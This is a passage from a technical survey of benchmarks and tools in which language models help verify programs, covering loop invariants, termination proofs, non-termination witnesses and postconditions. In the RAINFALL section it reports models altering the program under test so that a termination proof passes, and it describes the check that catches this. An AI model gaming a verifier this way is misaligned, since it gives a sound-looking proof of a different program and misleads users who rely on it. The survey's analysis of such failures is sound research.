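| Claude Opus 4.1 | 487 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 419 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 5 | 0 |

The number of correct invariants, in the first column, separates the models well but is a poor guide to how much they help. GPT-5.2 wrote 710 correct invariants (82%), which led to 21 additional solutions with a 60-second limit and one with a 500-second limit. With two solved examples in the prompt, it wrote 54 more correct invariants, but the number of additional solutions at 60 seconds fell by one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 139 more correct invariants than o3, but each model's invariants led to 17 additional solutions.

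A model that always answered "true" would give a correct invariant for every problem, but it wouldn't help, because the second query would then be the original problem. Wei and colleagues concentrated on problems that Automizer can solve by itself, given time, so this model would probably rank first for correct invariants and score zero in the other two columns.

Something close to this happens in practice. Among 50 randomly chosen cases where a query from one of the three top models timed out, only 7 conditions were false. In 19 cases the model had repeated the program's own assertion, and in 4 more it had nearly done so. For one program with the assertion y² − 2x + y = 0, the proposed invariant was x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged. The second query then becomes trivial, but the first is as hard as the original problem. Nine other answers were simple facts, such as bounds,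 that did not describe what the loop does. Only 5 of the 50 were strong, informative conditions that Automizer could not handle in time.

A full count of GPT-5.2's failures lists 56 conditions that Automizer refuted and 490 cases in which one or both queries timed out. These 546 failures can't all be problems without a correct invariant, because there are only 156 such problems. The count presumably covers every answer that failed to make Automizer faster, since Wei and colleagues set out to explain those failures with it. If so, GPT-5.2's invariants sped up Automizer on about 320 of the 866 problems.

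### Why the gain nearly disappears at 500 seconds

Wei and colleagues take the drop from 21 to 1 as a sign that models struggle to find useful invariants for the hardest problems. Their choice of problems explains at least part of the drop. If Automizer can solve nearly every problem in the suite within the longer limit of 500 seconds, even good invariants can help it solve only a few more, and otherwise they can only save time.

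Problems that Automizer fails to solve are a better test of hard cases. Wu, Barrett and Narodytska assembled 47 such problems for LEMUR, each of which Automizer could not solve in ten minutes. Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24 of them, 19 within thirty seconds. LEMUR, upgraded to the same model, solved 20. One condition from a language model was often enough for the verifier to succeed. The set may be favourable, though, because the original LEMUR solved 19 of the 47 but only 12 of 50 problems that Wei and colleagues drew at random from those Automizer cannot solve.

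The size of the gain also depends on the verifier. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with ESBMC, which is weaker than Automizer on SV-COMP problems. ESBMC could prove only 455 of GPT-5.2's invariants correct, fewer than Automizer, but the invariants helped it solve 30 extra problems within 60 seconds, compared with 21 for Automizer. A measure of usefulness therefore means little unless the verifier and time limit are given.

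The comparison also gives Quokka more computing power than the baseline. Quokka's best result at 60 seconds, 25 extra problems, comes from sampling eight conditions for each problem and keeping the one that leads to the fastest proof. This takes sixteen simultaneous queries, while the baseline is a single run of Automizer. Sixteen runs of Automizer with different settings might also have solved some of the 25, but Wei and colleagues do not report such a test.

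They also conclude from the suite that the filtering and recombining in LaM4Inv, Clause2Inv and Loopy is becoming unnecessary as models improve. With GPT-5.2 in each system, Clause2Inv and LEMUR each added 13 problems at 60 seconds, while Quokka, which uses a single unprocessed condition, added 21. Loopy added none at 60 seconds and two at 500. But Loopy relies on Frama-C, which does not search for invariants itself, so its result reflects the weaker checker as much as the method. The comparison does not include a run of Houdini on a pool of GPT-5.2's answers with Automizer as the verifier, which would show whether the filtering still helps.

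## Ranking functions: proving that loops end

For the loop with lo, hi and mid, the ranking function was mid itself. But many loops that always end have no variable that decreases on every iteration.

### A loop with no linear ranking function

Li and colleagues, in their paper on ranking functions, use this loop, where x and y can start as any integers:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
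```

When x starts at 3 and y at −2, x rises to 6 before falling to 0. The table traces this run and gives three ways to show that it must end.

| x | y | Multiphase: (−y, x) | Lexicographic: (max(1 − y, 0), x) | Single: (1 − y)² + 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | (2, 3) | (3, 3) | 15 |
| 5 | −1 | (1, 5) | (2, 5) | 14 |
| 6 | 0 | (0, 6) | (1, 6) | 13 |
| 6 | 1 | (−1, 6) | (0, 6) | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | (−2, 5) | (0, 5) | 11 |
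| 3 | 3 | (−3, 3) | (0, 3) | 10 |
| 0 | 4 | (−4, 0) | (0, 0) | 9 |

A single ranking function is one expression that is at least 0 whenever a pass starts and falls on every pass. The simplest candidates are linear, of the form f = ax + by + c with fixed numbers a, b and c. One pass changes f by a predictable amount:

f(x, y) − f(x − y, y + 1) = ay − b

This difference has to be positive for every y. If a is not zero, ay − b is negative for large y or for very negative y, so f rises on some passes. If a is zero, f depends only on y, and b must be negative for f to fall. But then f is negative once y is large enough, and the loop can start with such a y and a positive x, so no linear function works.

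A multiphase ranking function is a list of expressions, one of which is active on each pass through the loop. The active expression is at least 0 before the pass and lower afterwards, while all the earlier ones are already negative and stay negative. Each phase can last only finitely many passes. In the pair (−y, x), −y is active while y ≤ 0, since y rises by 1 on each pass. Once y is at least 1, −y stays negative and every pass lowers x by at least 1.

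In a lexicographic ranking function, all the expressions must be at least 0 at the start of every pass, and the first one that changes must fall. The later ones may then jump to any value, as the minutes on a countdown timer jump from 0 to 59 when the hours drop by one. The pair (−y, x) breaks this rule because −y becomes negative, but replacing −y with max(1 − y, 0) fixes this.

The loop also has a single ranking function, though not a linear one. Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, work through the same loop with the sign of y reversed. With the sign changed back, their function is (1 − y)² + 2x, which falls by 1 on every pass.

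Conventional tools usually fix a template, such as a pair of linear expressions, and let a solver find the coefficients. If no ranking function for the loop fits the template, the search fails. A language model can propose an expression of any form, and a checker can test it.

### Loopy's 281 programs

In 2024, Kamath and colleagues tested their tool, Loopy, on 281 single-loop C programs that they believed to terminate. Loopy prompted GPT-4 for a ranking function and then for the invariants needed to support it, filtered the invariants with Houdini, and passed the result to Frama-C.

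| System | Programs proved to end |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a basic prompt | 49 (17%) |
| Loopy | 181 (64%) |
| Ultimate Automizer | 236 (84%) |
| Loopy or Automizer | 255 (91%) |

Loopy proved that 133 programs terminate with a prompt that explained only what a ranking function is. Explaining lexicographic functions added 37 programs, and explaining multiphase functions added 11. Automizer solved 74 programs that Loopy did not, and Loopy solved 19 that Automizer did not.

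These percentages give some loops too much weight because the collection contains duplicates. Li and colleagues removed 93 of them, a third of the collection, when they reused it in 2026.

### RAINFALL: four slots and three checks

RAINFALL, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, asks for code instead of a formula, on the theory that models have seen far more code than ranking functions. It marks four slots in the program, and the model fills them with variables and assertions that together encode the ranking function. A correct answer for the loop above looks like this:

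```
int old1, old2, new1 = -y, new2 = x;         // slot 1
while (x > 0) {
    old1 = new1; old2 = new2;                // slot 2
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
    new1 = -y; new2 = x;                     // slot 3
    assert((old1 >= 0 && old1 > new1) ||     // slot 4
           (old1 < 0 && new1 < 0 &&
            old2 >= 0 && old2 > new2));
    assert(new2 >= 0 || !(x > 0));
}
```

The first assertion requires each pass to have an active expression. The second requires the guard to be false once the last expression is negative. Three checks follow, which Li and colleagues illustrate with faulty answers for this loop:

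1. **Is the program unchanged?** RAINFALL removes the slots and compares the rest with the original. One faulty answer replaces x = x − y with x = x − 1 and offers x as the ranking function.
2. **Are the assertions complete?** Another answer uses the right pair, (−y, x), but does not require x to fall in the second phase. A loop in which x grew for ever would satisfy its assertions too.
3. **Do the assertions hold?** Automizer tries to prove them. It refutes the pair (−y, x − 2) with a pass that starts at x = 1 and y = 1, where both expressions are already −1.

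If a check fails, the next prompt contains the faulty program and the diagnosis, such as the altered line or Automizer's counterexample. RAINFALL allows six queries in total.

The first check is needed because Automizer proves assertions about whatever program it receives. If the model rewrites the loop to include x = x − 1, all the assertions hold and the proof is sound, but it applies to a different program. Any loop can be made to terminate by rewriting it, so without this check a high score could partly measure how often the model rewrote the loop.

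On 170 of the test programs, the check caught three such changes, while the completeness check found 16 errors and the assertion check found 5. RAINFALL's lead on those programs over the variant that asks for a formula directly is also only three. *DafnyPro* (2026) points out the same problem in earlier tools for annotating Dafny programs, which do not stop a model from altering the code.

An expression in a slot could also change a variable. For example, "new2 = --x" appears only to record x but also lowers it. RAINFALL rejects expressions with such side effects, although none occurred in the experiments.

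### 333 of 358 programs

The trial used the 188 programs left from Loopy's collection and 170 from the test set of an older tool, FreqTerm. Some programs appear in both sets, so they count twice. RAINFALL and Loopy used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and every tool had 30 minutes per program.

| System | Loopy's programs (188) | FreqTerm's programs (170) | Total (358) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAINFALL | 172 | 161 | 333 (93.0%) |
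| RAINFALL, asking for a formula directly | 168 | 158 | 326 (91.1%) |
| Loopy | 164 | 150 | 314 (87.7%) |
| PROTON 2.1 | 163 | 148 | 311 (86.9%) |
| Ultimate Automizer | 167 | 116 | 283 (79.1%) |
| AProVE | 159 | 123 | 282 (78.8%) |
| PROTON 2.1's language model alone | 4 | 11 | 15 (4.2%) |

RAINFALL's lead over Automizer comes almost entirely from FreqTerm's programs. On Loopy's programs, RAINFALL solved only five more than Automizer and took 47 seconds per solved program, while Automizer took 5 seconds. Loopy now proves that 87% of its own programs terminate, up from 64% in 2024. The newer model is the most likely reason, though removing the duplicate programs also changed the percentage.

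SV-COMP (2026) ranked PROTON first for termination, ahead of Automizer and AProVE. *PROTON*, by Metta, Karmarkar and Madhukar, describes the original version, which looks for loops that never end. It adds assertions that fail if the program returns to an earlier state, and uses a bounded model checker to look for a failure. Version 2.1 adds a small language model, trained to guess ranking functions, for programs that the other methods leave undecided. PROTON accepts a guess if random tests and a check of the first few passes through the loop do not refute it, but this does not prove that the loop ends.

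The small model contributed little here, so PROTON's score of 311 comes almost entirely from its conventional methods. PROTON and RAINFALL complement each other well, together solving 346 programs, or 96.6%.

Another approach is to ask the model for a loop bound, an upper limit on the number of passes. The loop in the run above makes six passes, so 15 would be a valid bound. Gong, Huang and He (2026) chose bounds in *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* because they consider exact proofs too fragile to ask of a model. Their system, LIFT, proved 152 of 171 programs in their own test, but 140 of 170 when Li and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek and a limit of six queries.

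### What the parts contribute, and other models

Li and colleagues tested the parts of RAINFALL on FreqTerm's 170 programs. DeepSeek's first answer was correct for 140 programs without solved examples in the prompt and for 145 with them. Repair raised the count to 161. When the feedback was only that the answer had failed, the count was 155. When DeepSeek started afresh with the full diagnosis but without the failed answer, the count was 159. Luck in sampling could explain some of these small differences.

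Across all 358 programs, asking for a formula directly gave more correct answers on the first query, 312 against 302 with the slots. But it stopped improving after three queries, at 326, and by then the slots had reached 331. Li and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek saw some of the benchmark's ranking functions during training. They argue that the slots reduce this risk because no public benchmark contains the assertions in that form. The slots protect only partially, since a model that has memorized (−y, x) can easily write it into them.

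Other models gave these results on the 170 programs:

| Model in RAINFALL | Solved | Average output tokens | Average cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 163 | 2,668 | $0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 161 | 13,277 | $0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 160 | 10,741 | $0.287 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 156 | 32,004 | $0.039 |
| Qwen-Plus 3.6 | 138 | 38,132 | $0.077 |

The best three models are within three programs of each other, so the suite can no longer distinguish them. For three of the nine programs that RAINFALL missed with DeepSeek, the ranking function was valid, but the checker, Automizer, confirmed it only when given ten minutes instead of one. GPT-5.5 solved another three, and PROTON can solve the remaining three.

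### Several loops, and overflow

RAINFALL accepts only programs with a single loop. Li and colleagues note that known methods can reduce a program with several or nested loops to a set of single-loop programs, but Medley and Manolios found that a model may be bad at this reduction.

One study tested two open-weight models in ACL2s, a theorem prover that accepts a function only after a proof that it terminates. The functions use recursion instead of loops, and the model has to supply a quantity that falls with every recursive call. The 42 test problems came from a university course and past termination competitions. The stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 70% of the course problems and 93% of the competition problems, compared with 65% and 63% for ACL2s's own analysis.

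One of the hardest problems repeatedly replaces a with 3a and b with 2b as long as 0 < a < b. Both numbers grow, but the ratio b/a shrinks by a third each time. The model found a ranking function, 3b/a rounded down, in two of twenty attempts. Each replacement lowers 3b/a by b/a, which is more than 1, so the rounded value falls too.

Medley and Manolios then joined known functions into new ones to guard against memorisation. In the simplest construction, a flag decides which of two functions runs, and the sum of their ranking functions always proves that the combination ends. The model often failed to prove that a combination ends even when it could prove that each function ends separately. Explaining the construction in the prompt did not improve the results much.

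To fix this, ACL2s split each function into its loops, and the model handled one loop at a time. This solved 39% more problems than the model alone and more than three times as many as ACL2s's own analysis. The feedback experiments were also consistent with RAINFALL's. Showing the model the latest error helped, but showing it a full history of failed attempts made the results worse.

The RAINFALL study also ignores integer overflow. If the example loop starts with x = 1 and y = −2,147,483,648, the first subtraction gives 2,147,483,649, which does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. The C standard leaves the result undefined, so the proof that the loop ends applies to mathematical integers. Li and colleagues leave overflow to a separate safety check.

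### Programs that run for ever

All 358 programs in the trial terminate. A system must prove termination to score, so it cannot succeed by answering "it ends" every time. But the suite does not test whether a model can recognise a loop that runs forever, which is often the bug a programmer is looking for.

In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) built a test from 115 terminating and 115 non-terminating programs, translated from C into Python. To judge a claim of non-termination, they treat a run that reaches a time limit as endless. This is not conclusive, because the program may just be slow.

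Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, ran a larger test on 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025, of which 34.4% can run for ever. They used the competition's scoring:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says that the program always ends | +2 |
| Correctly says that it can run for ever, with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correctly says that it can run for ever, without a valid witness | 0 |
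| Unknown | 0 |
| Wrongly says that it can run for ever | −16 |
| Wrongly says that it always ends | −32 |

A witness is a graph that describes an endless run. For a loop that adds 2 to x while x is even, the graph would lead from the start into the loop and then repeat a cycle, with the assumption that x is even. Automizer checks whether the program can follow that path.

With these penalties, answering "it ends" for every program would lose an average of almost ten points per program. Sultan and colleagues therefore also tried sampling ten answers and reporting "unknown" unless all the definite verdicts agreed. The maximum score is 4,079.

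| System | One answer | Ten answers, unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| Ultimate Automizer | 3,334 | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

GPT-5 and Claude beat Automizer only with the unanimous vote. The comparison also favours the models because they earn two points for a correct "it ends" without giving a ranking function or any other argument. Medley and Manolios object to this lack of proofs, and add that the programs are public and that the models did not run under the competition's time and hardware limits. The scores are good evidence that GPT-5 usually gives the right verdict, but a user who wants a guarantee would still need a proof.

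The models did much worse when the scoring required evidence. Automizer accepted witnesses for only 41% of GPT-5's correct claims of non-termination, and for about the same share of Claude's. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so bad formatting was not the main cause. The competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so 41% may be somewhat too low.

Models seem to do much better on shorter programs. The programs for which GPT-5 gave valid witnesses averaged 4,874 tokens, compared with 10,356 for those where its witnesses were rejected. On 40 short programs, Claude's first witness was valid 80% of the time.

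For the same 40 programs, Sultan and colleagues also asked for a formula that describes exactly which inputs make the program run for ever. One of their examples amounts to this loop:

```
while y > 0:
    if x < 0: y = -x - 1
    else:     y = y - 1
```

If x is at least 0, y decreases until the loop ends. If x is −1, y becomes 0 and the loop also ends. For any smaller x, y becomes positive and stays positive, so the answer is "x < −1 and y > 0". Z3 compares the model's formula with one written by a human annotator, and equivalent formulas count as correct. A formula that covers only some of the endless runs counts as wrong, even though it identifies a real bug.

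Claude's first formula was correct 87% of the time on the original set and 77% of the time on 40 further programs with products and squares. The formulas in the original set had at most two input variables, so these results do not carry over to large programs. In a preliminary experiment by Medley and Manolios, GPT-5 produced a witness of non-termination for a problem that no tool in the 2025 Termination Competition had solved.

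## Postconditions judged by tests and by planted bugs

An invariant or a ranking function helps prove a property that the benchmark fixes in advance, whereas a postcondition states the property to be proved. Benchmarks for postconditions need two scores, because even the trivial postcondition "true" would pass a check for violations alone. A postcondition is correct if correct code never violates it, and complete if broken code does.

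### Sorting and four broken versions

Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers in ascending order. Given [3, 1, 3], a correct version returns [1, 3, 3]. Of four mutants, the first returns the list unchanged, the second drops repeated values, the third replaces every number with zero, and the fourth sorts in descending order.

| Postcondition | Correct: [1, 3, 3] | Unchanged: [3, 1, 3] | No repeats: [1, 3] | Zeros: [0, 0, 0] | Descending: [3, 3, 1] |
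|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output has the same length as the input | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| No element is larger than the next | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| No element is larger than the next, and every value occurs as often as in the input | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Every element is smaller than the next | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |

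"The output has the same length" is correct but very weak, since it catches only one mutant. The last postcondition catches three, but it also rejects the correct output. Catching mutants therefore counts in a postcondition's favor only if the postcondition is correct.

Both scores depend on the tests. If every test list had contained distinct numbers, the last postcondition would have been judged correct. The mutant that drops repeats would also have passed every test, so it would not have been identified as buggy.

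Comparing the text with a reference works no better for postconditions than for invariants. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) gives five ways to write in Python that a list is in order, and a text comparison would match at most one of them. All five also accept an empty list for any input, so a match would not show that the postcondition is complete.

### From an English description to an assertion

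Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, defined both scores for postconditions that language models write. Let r be a correct reference program, T a set of test inputs and M a set of mutants. A postcondition p counts as correct if p(i, r(i)) holds for every input i in T. Its completeness score is the share of mutants that it catches on at least one test:

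|{c ∈ M : p(i, c(i)) is false for some i ∈ T}| / |M|

With [3, 1, 3] as the only test, "same length" scores 1/4. The ideal answer is the strongest postcondition, which describes exactly what r does, but computing it is intractable.

The problems came from EvalPlus, a set of 164 short Python tasks with an English description, a reference solution and an average of 775 tests each. The models had to turn each description into a Python assertion. One prompt was for a postcondition in general, and a "simple" prompt was for a postcondition covering just one aspect of what the function does. Each model gave ten answers per prompt.

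Endres and colleagues made the mutants by having GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem and another 200 with a deliberate error. They discarded the programs that passed every test and kept one from each group that failed the same tests. This left between 4 and 233 mutants per problem, with a median of 55. They preferred this to the usual method of changing one or two operators in the reference solution, because a programmer's mistake may involve a different kind of loop or library function.

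The table gives the results when the models saw only the description.

| Model and prompt | Single answers that are correct | Problems with a correct answer among ten | Single answers that catch every mutant | Average share of mutants a correct answer catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, general | 63% | 144 of 164 | 35.1% | 85% |
| GPT-4, simple | 77% | 158 of 164 | 9.2% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5, general | 46% | 143 of 164 | 15.4% | 72% |
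| GPT-3.5, simple | 55% | 143 of 164 | 8.1% | 55% |
| StarChat, general | 21% | 134 of 164 | 0.8% | 24% |
| StarChat, simple | 25% | 139 of 164 | 1.5% | 24% |

The simple prompt made every model's postconditions more likely to be correct, but it made those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 much weaker. One task was to replace single spaces in a text with underscores and longer runs of spaces with a dash. With the general prompt, GPT-4 tried to describe the whole behaviour and got it wrong. With the simple prompt, it stated that the result contains no spaces, which is true but would also hold for a function that returns an empty text.

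In their introduction, Endres and colleagues report correct postconditions for up to 96% of problems, and say that correct postconditions catch up to 81% of buggy programs on average. The 96% is GPT-4's result with the simple prompt and ten attempts, while the 81% comes from a different prompt, the general one, and counts only the bugs that GPT-3.5 made without being told to. With the simple prompt, GPT-4's correct postconditions caught 40% of those bugs.

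What the assertions check explains much of the weakness. Of 900 answers that GPT-4 gave to the simple prompt, 47% included a type check, such as that the result is an integer. Postconditions with a type check caught 27% of the mutants on average, while those that checked whether part of the result equals a computed value caught 89%. Only 17.5% of the answers included such an equality check.

The tests seem to have been thorough enough for the correctness score. Endres and colleagues inspected the 900 answers by hand and found that gaps in the tests had affected only 1.1%. With the much smaller test suite of HumanEval, from which EvalPlus took its problems, 7% of GPT-4's successes within ten attempts would have been false.

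### Bugs from real Java projects

Endres and colleagues then tried the simple prompt on 525 historical bugs from Defects4J, which contains the faulty and repaired versions of each piece of code. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed all tests on the repaired version and failed at least one on the faulty version.

One of the bugs was in a function that wraps text. Its documentation said that the width parameter sets the number of characters per line, but the function sometimes produced longer lines. Without seeing the code, GPT-4 wrote an assertion that no line of the result is longer than the width, and this assertion caught the bug.

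GPT-4 caught 47 bugs when it saw the faulty code and 35 when it saw only the comments and some surrounding code. Together, GPT-4 and StarChat caught 64, or 12.2%. Endres and colleagues compared these postconditions with TOGA, a neural system that predicts what a test should expect. The two approaches caught 101 bugs in total, but both caught only five of them. TOGA could not find 52 of the 64 because its test generator produced no test that reached the faulty code. Most of the bugs TOGA caught involve exceptions, which the postconditions did not cover.

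Daikon's postconditions caught only three of those 101 bugs, and two of the three postconditions were false in general. One stated that a result is always close to 1.0 or 1.5, because the tests had produced no other values. The comparison is unfavourable to Daikon because the bugs were chosen based on the other two tools' successes. Daikon also learned from the faulty code, so it could easily record the fault as normal behaviour.

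The count of 64 depends on having a repaired version of the code to test against. Only 39% of GPT-4's single answers were correct even when it was given the code, and 27% did not compile. Endres and colleagues could use the repaired version to discard the wrong ones. A developer looking for an unknown bug has no such version, so a failed assertion may mean that either the code or the postcondition is wrong.

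### FormalBench: a verifier instead of tests

A verifier can establish correctness for every input, but this makes the task harder. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduced FormalBench, a set of 700 short Java programs. The model is given a program and writes a specification for it in JML, a specification language for Java. The verifier OpenJML then tries to prove that the program meets the specification.

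One of the programs adds 2 to a number num, t times. Its postcondition, result = num + 2t, would be a complete answer in a test-based benchmark. OpenJML also needs the loop invariant res = num + 2(i − 1), bounds on the counter i, and a precondition that keeps the sum small enough for a Java integer, so a model can fail even with the correct postcondition.

With a basic prompt, the best models succeeded on about 10% of the programs, and GPT-4o had the highest rate at 11.2%. Worked examples and step-by-step instructions raised the best result to 16.6%, for DeepSeek-V3. When the models could also repair their answers with advice about each type of error, the rate reached about 20%. For programs with loops, the rate stayed below 10% with every prompt.

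Many of the failures had little to do with understanding the program. With the basic prompt, about a quarter of the answers were not JML, and some were ordinary comments. Others used JML's notation for sums, which OpenJML cannot reason about. OpenJML also returned "unknown" for about a third of GPT-4o's answers to the basic prompt. Le-Cong and colleagues found that these specifications were generally better than the ones that failed, so the success rate is a lower bound on the share that were correct.

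The figures are also dated. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on 662 of the programs in *Spec-Harness*, and the best combination of prompt and model reached 37.6%. On a sample of 120, coding agents that could call the verifier reached 68% to 87%, although far fewer of their specifications captured what the programs do.

Part of this rise comes from a more lenient check. Misu and colleagues told OpenJML not to report arithmetic overflow and to assume that inputs are never null, while Le-Cong and colleagues did neither. When Misu and colleagues used FormalBench's settings to recheck 100 specifications that had passed their own check, 45 failed.

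### Rewriting a program without changing its meaning

A model that understands a program should still understand it after a rewrite that doesn't change its behavior. Le-Cong and colleagues used 18 kinds of rewrite, such as renaming a variable, turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, or replacing a < b with b > a. They produced 6,219 variants and tested three models on 1,794 of the more natural-looking ones.

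The flip rate is the share of a program's variants for which the model's new specification does not pass the verifier, given that its specification for the original program passed.

| Model | Success on the originals | Success on the variants | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 7.8% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 10.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 8.3% | 39.2% |

Le-Cong and colleagues conclude that the models depend on the form of the code more than on its meaning. The flip rate counts only changes for the worse, though, and the middle columns suggest a milder reading. If GPT-4o had lost 29.2% of its successes and gained none, its success rate would have dropped from 11.9% to about 8.4%. It dropped only to 10.9%, so roughly a quarter of its successes on the variants must be on programs whose original version it had failed.

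Some of these changes would probably have happened without any rewriting, because the models sampled their answers randomly, at a temperature of 0.7. If a model has a 70% chance of success on a program, a second attempt at the same text fails 30% of the time. To isolate the effect of the rewrites, the published formula would have to subtract the rate at which results change between repeated attempts at the original, and it does not. The success rate was 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points lower on the variants, which is better evidence that rewriting does harm, but the harm is small.

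### Mutants and a verifier that gives up

FormalBench also measures completeness with mutants, which a standard tool makes by changing operators and similar details. The score is the share of mutants for which OpenJML fails to prove the specification. A timeout counts as a failure, even if the specification has nothing to do with the change.

Misu and colleagues show the effect on a function that swaps upper and lower case, using 33 mutants. An empty specification scores 0.09, because OpenJML cannot prove that some mutants are safe to run. An exact specification scores only 0.94, because two mutants behave like the original. Across 55 specifications, only 27% of the detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Another 32% were timeouts, and the rest were other failures in the mutated code.

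The measure is also undefined for a specification that the original program fails. In FormalBench's results, CodeLlama, an older open model, has a completeness of 100% but a success rate of 0.1%, or one program out of 700.

Even so, FormalBench's score ranks specifications fairly well. Le-Cong and colleagues had people sort 20 specifications into complete and incomplete ones, and the score averaged 0.91 for the complete ones and 0.77 for the incomplete ones. Misu and colleagues found that FormalBench's score correlated better with human ratings of the 55 specifications than their own rival measure did (0.72 against 0.45). FormalBench's score is therefore useful for comparing models that succeed on similar programs, but a single value such as 0.77 has no direct meaning.

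### PostcondBench: methods from 121 projects

EvalPlus and FormalBench consist of small, self-contained programs. Zhang and Zhai built PostcondBench from 210 Python and 210 Java methods in 121 open-source projects. The methods average about 30 lines. Zhang and Zhai started with 10,000 popular repositories, of which 941 could run automatically, and selected methods that had a proper comment, some complexity and tests that execute at least 90% of the lines.

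Standard tools made some of the mutants through small changes, such as flipping a condition or returning nothing instead of a value. GPT-4o mini, instructed to introduce a defect, made the others by rewriting single lines that contained a condition, a loop header or a method call. Zhang and Zhai discarded mutants that passed all the tests, since these might not be broken, and mutants that crashed, since a crash ends the run before it reaches the postcondition. About 24 mutants per method remained.

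Let eval(m, p) be 1 if method m passes all its tests and never violates the set of postconditions p, 0 if it violates p, and −1 if the run fails for another reason. For a method m with mutants b₁ to b_q, the set p is complete if

eval(m, p) = 1 and eval(b_h, p) = 0 for every h from 1 to q

This measure is stricter than the fraction that Endres and colleagues used. A set that catches 23 of 24 mutants is incomplete and gets no credit. A perfect score is still possible, because GPT-5 mini or two human experts had already written a complete set for every method in the benchmark.

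| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Complete, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 6.4% |

These figures are averages over both languages and three kinds of prompt, which contained the code, the comment or both. GPT-5 did best when given both the code and the comment, with 17% of its Python answers and 43% of its Java answers complete. With the same prompt, its answers were correct for 34% of the Python methods that need other code from their project and 42% of those that don't. In Java, the figures were 66% and 77%.

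Most of the incomplete answers constrain the return value too loosely. In a sample of 50 mutants that correct answers had missed, 78% were missed because of this kind of gap. For example, one method computes the distance between two points, and a mutant starts the sum of squares at 1 instead of 0 whenever the points differ. Claude's postconditions stated that the result is a decimal number, that it is never negative, and that it is zero exactly when the points are equal. The mutant satisfies all three. GPT-5 also included the distance formula, which caught the mutant.

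Many of the incorrect answers had a simpler cause. In a sample of 50, 54% misused the specification language, for instance by referring to the earlier value of a variable that did not exist when the method started. When Zhang and Zhai added a short guide to the notation, GPT-5's correct answers rose from 52% to 77% and its complete answers from 30% to 40%. The 17% and 43% thus partly measure how well GPT-5 knew two notations, and better instructions can raise its scores above those figures.

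### What the mutants leave out

Zhang and Zhai's main argument for mutants is that they are more plentiful than real bugs. A collection of real bugs usually has one faulty version per method, and catching one bug doesn't show how much of the method's behaviour a postcondition covers. They also cite a 2014 study by René Just and colleagues, which found that mutants are closely linked to real faults. They call the score a proxy, not a final measure of meaning.

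They also tested whether the score depends on the particular mutants. Leaving out any single type of operator changed the average completeness by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's completeness was 33.1% with a random 10% of the mutants, 26.2% with 80% and 25.5% with all of them, so adding more mutants from the same two sources would hardly change it.

Without the mutants that GPT-4o mini wrote, Claude's completeness would have been 29.4% instead of 20.7%, and GPT-5's lead over Claude would have shrunk from about five percentage points to less than two. The mutants from the two sources evidently contain different kinds of bugs. Mutants from a third source could lower the scores again, possibly by different amounts for different models.

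*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses real errors instead of planted bugs. For its 2,494 programming puzzles, the wrong outputs come from language models' genuine attempts at solutions. It also includes 500 real issues from Python projects, with the code before and after the repair. Models had to write a precondition and a postcondition as Python functions. GPT-5 mini did best on the puzzles, with 47.0% of its specifications both correct and complete. On the real projects, the best result was 20.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

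On the puzzles, correctness was higher than completeness for nearly every model, as in PostcondBench. On the real projects, completeness was mostly higher, with Claude scoring 37.4% on correctness and 57.2% on completeness. Part of this reversal comes from the scoring. PostcondBench counts completeness only for correct answers, but CodeSpecBench also counts it for incorrect ones, so a specification that rejects everything gets full marks for completeness there.

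Zhang and Zhai dropped 87 of the 297 Python methods and 24 of the 234 Java methods they had sampled, because nobody could write a complete postcondition for them. Some return a stream of values that a program can read only once, so checking the values would use them up. Others run tasks in parallel, or print a message without changing the program's data. The scores therefore describe methods that are relatively easy to specify.

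Tests can also be too strict. One mutant of a function that finds the points nearest to a location returned a valid answer, but the project's test expected a different one. A good postcondition would accept both, so the score would have counted this as a missed bug. The two experts noticed this and removed the mutant.

Neither score shows whether a model worked out what the program is for or copied what the code does. The distance formula that caught the mutant repeats the method's own computation, and a postcondition copied from a method with a mistake would contain the same mistake. On PostcondBench, 29.0% of GPT-5's answers were complete when it saw only the code and 29.8% when it also saw the comment, so the comment made almost no difference. When it saw only the comment, which is closest to writing a specification before the program exists, 17.7% were complete.

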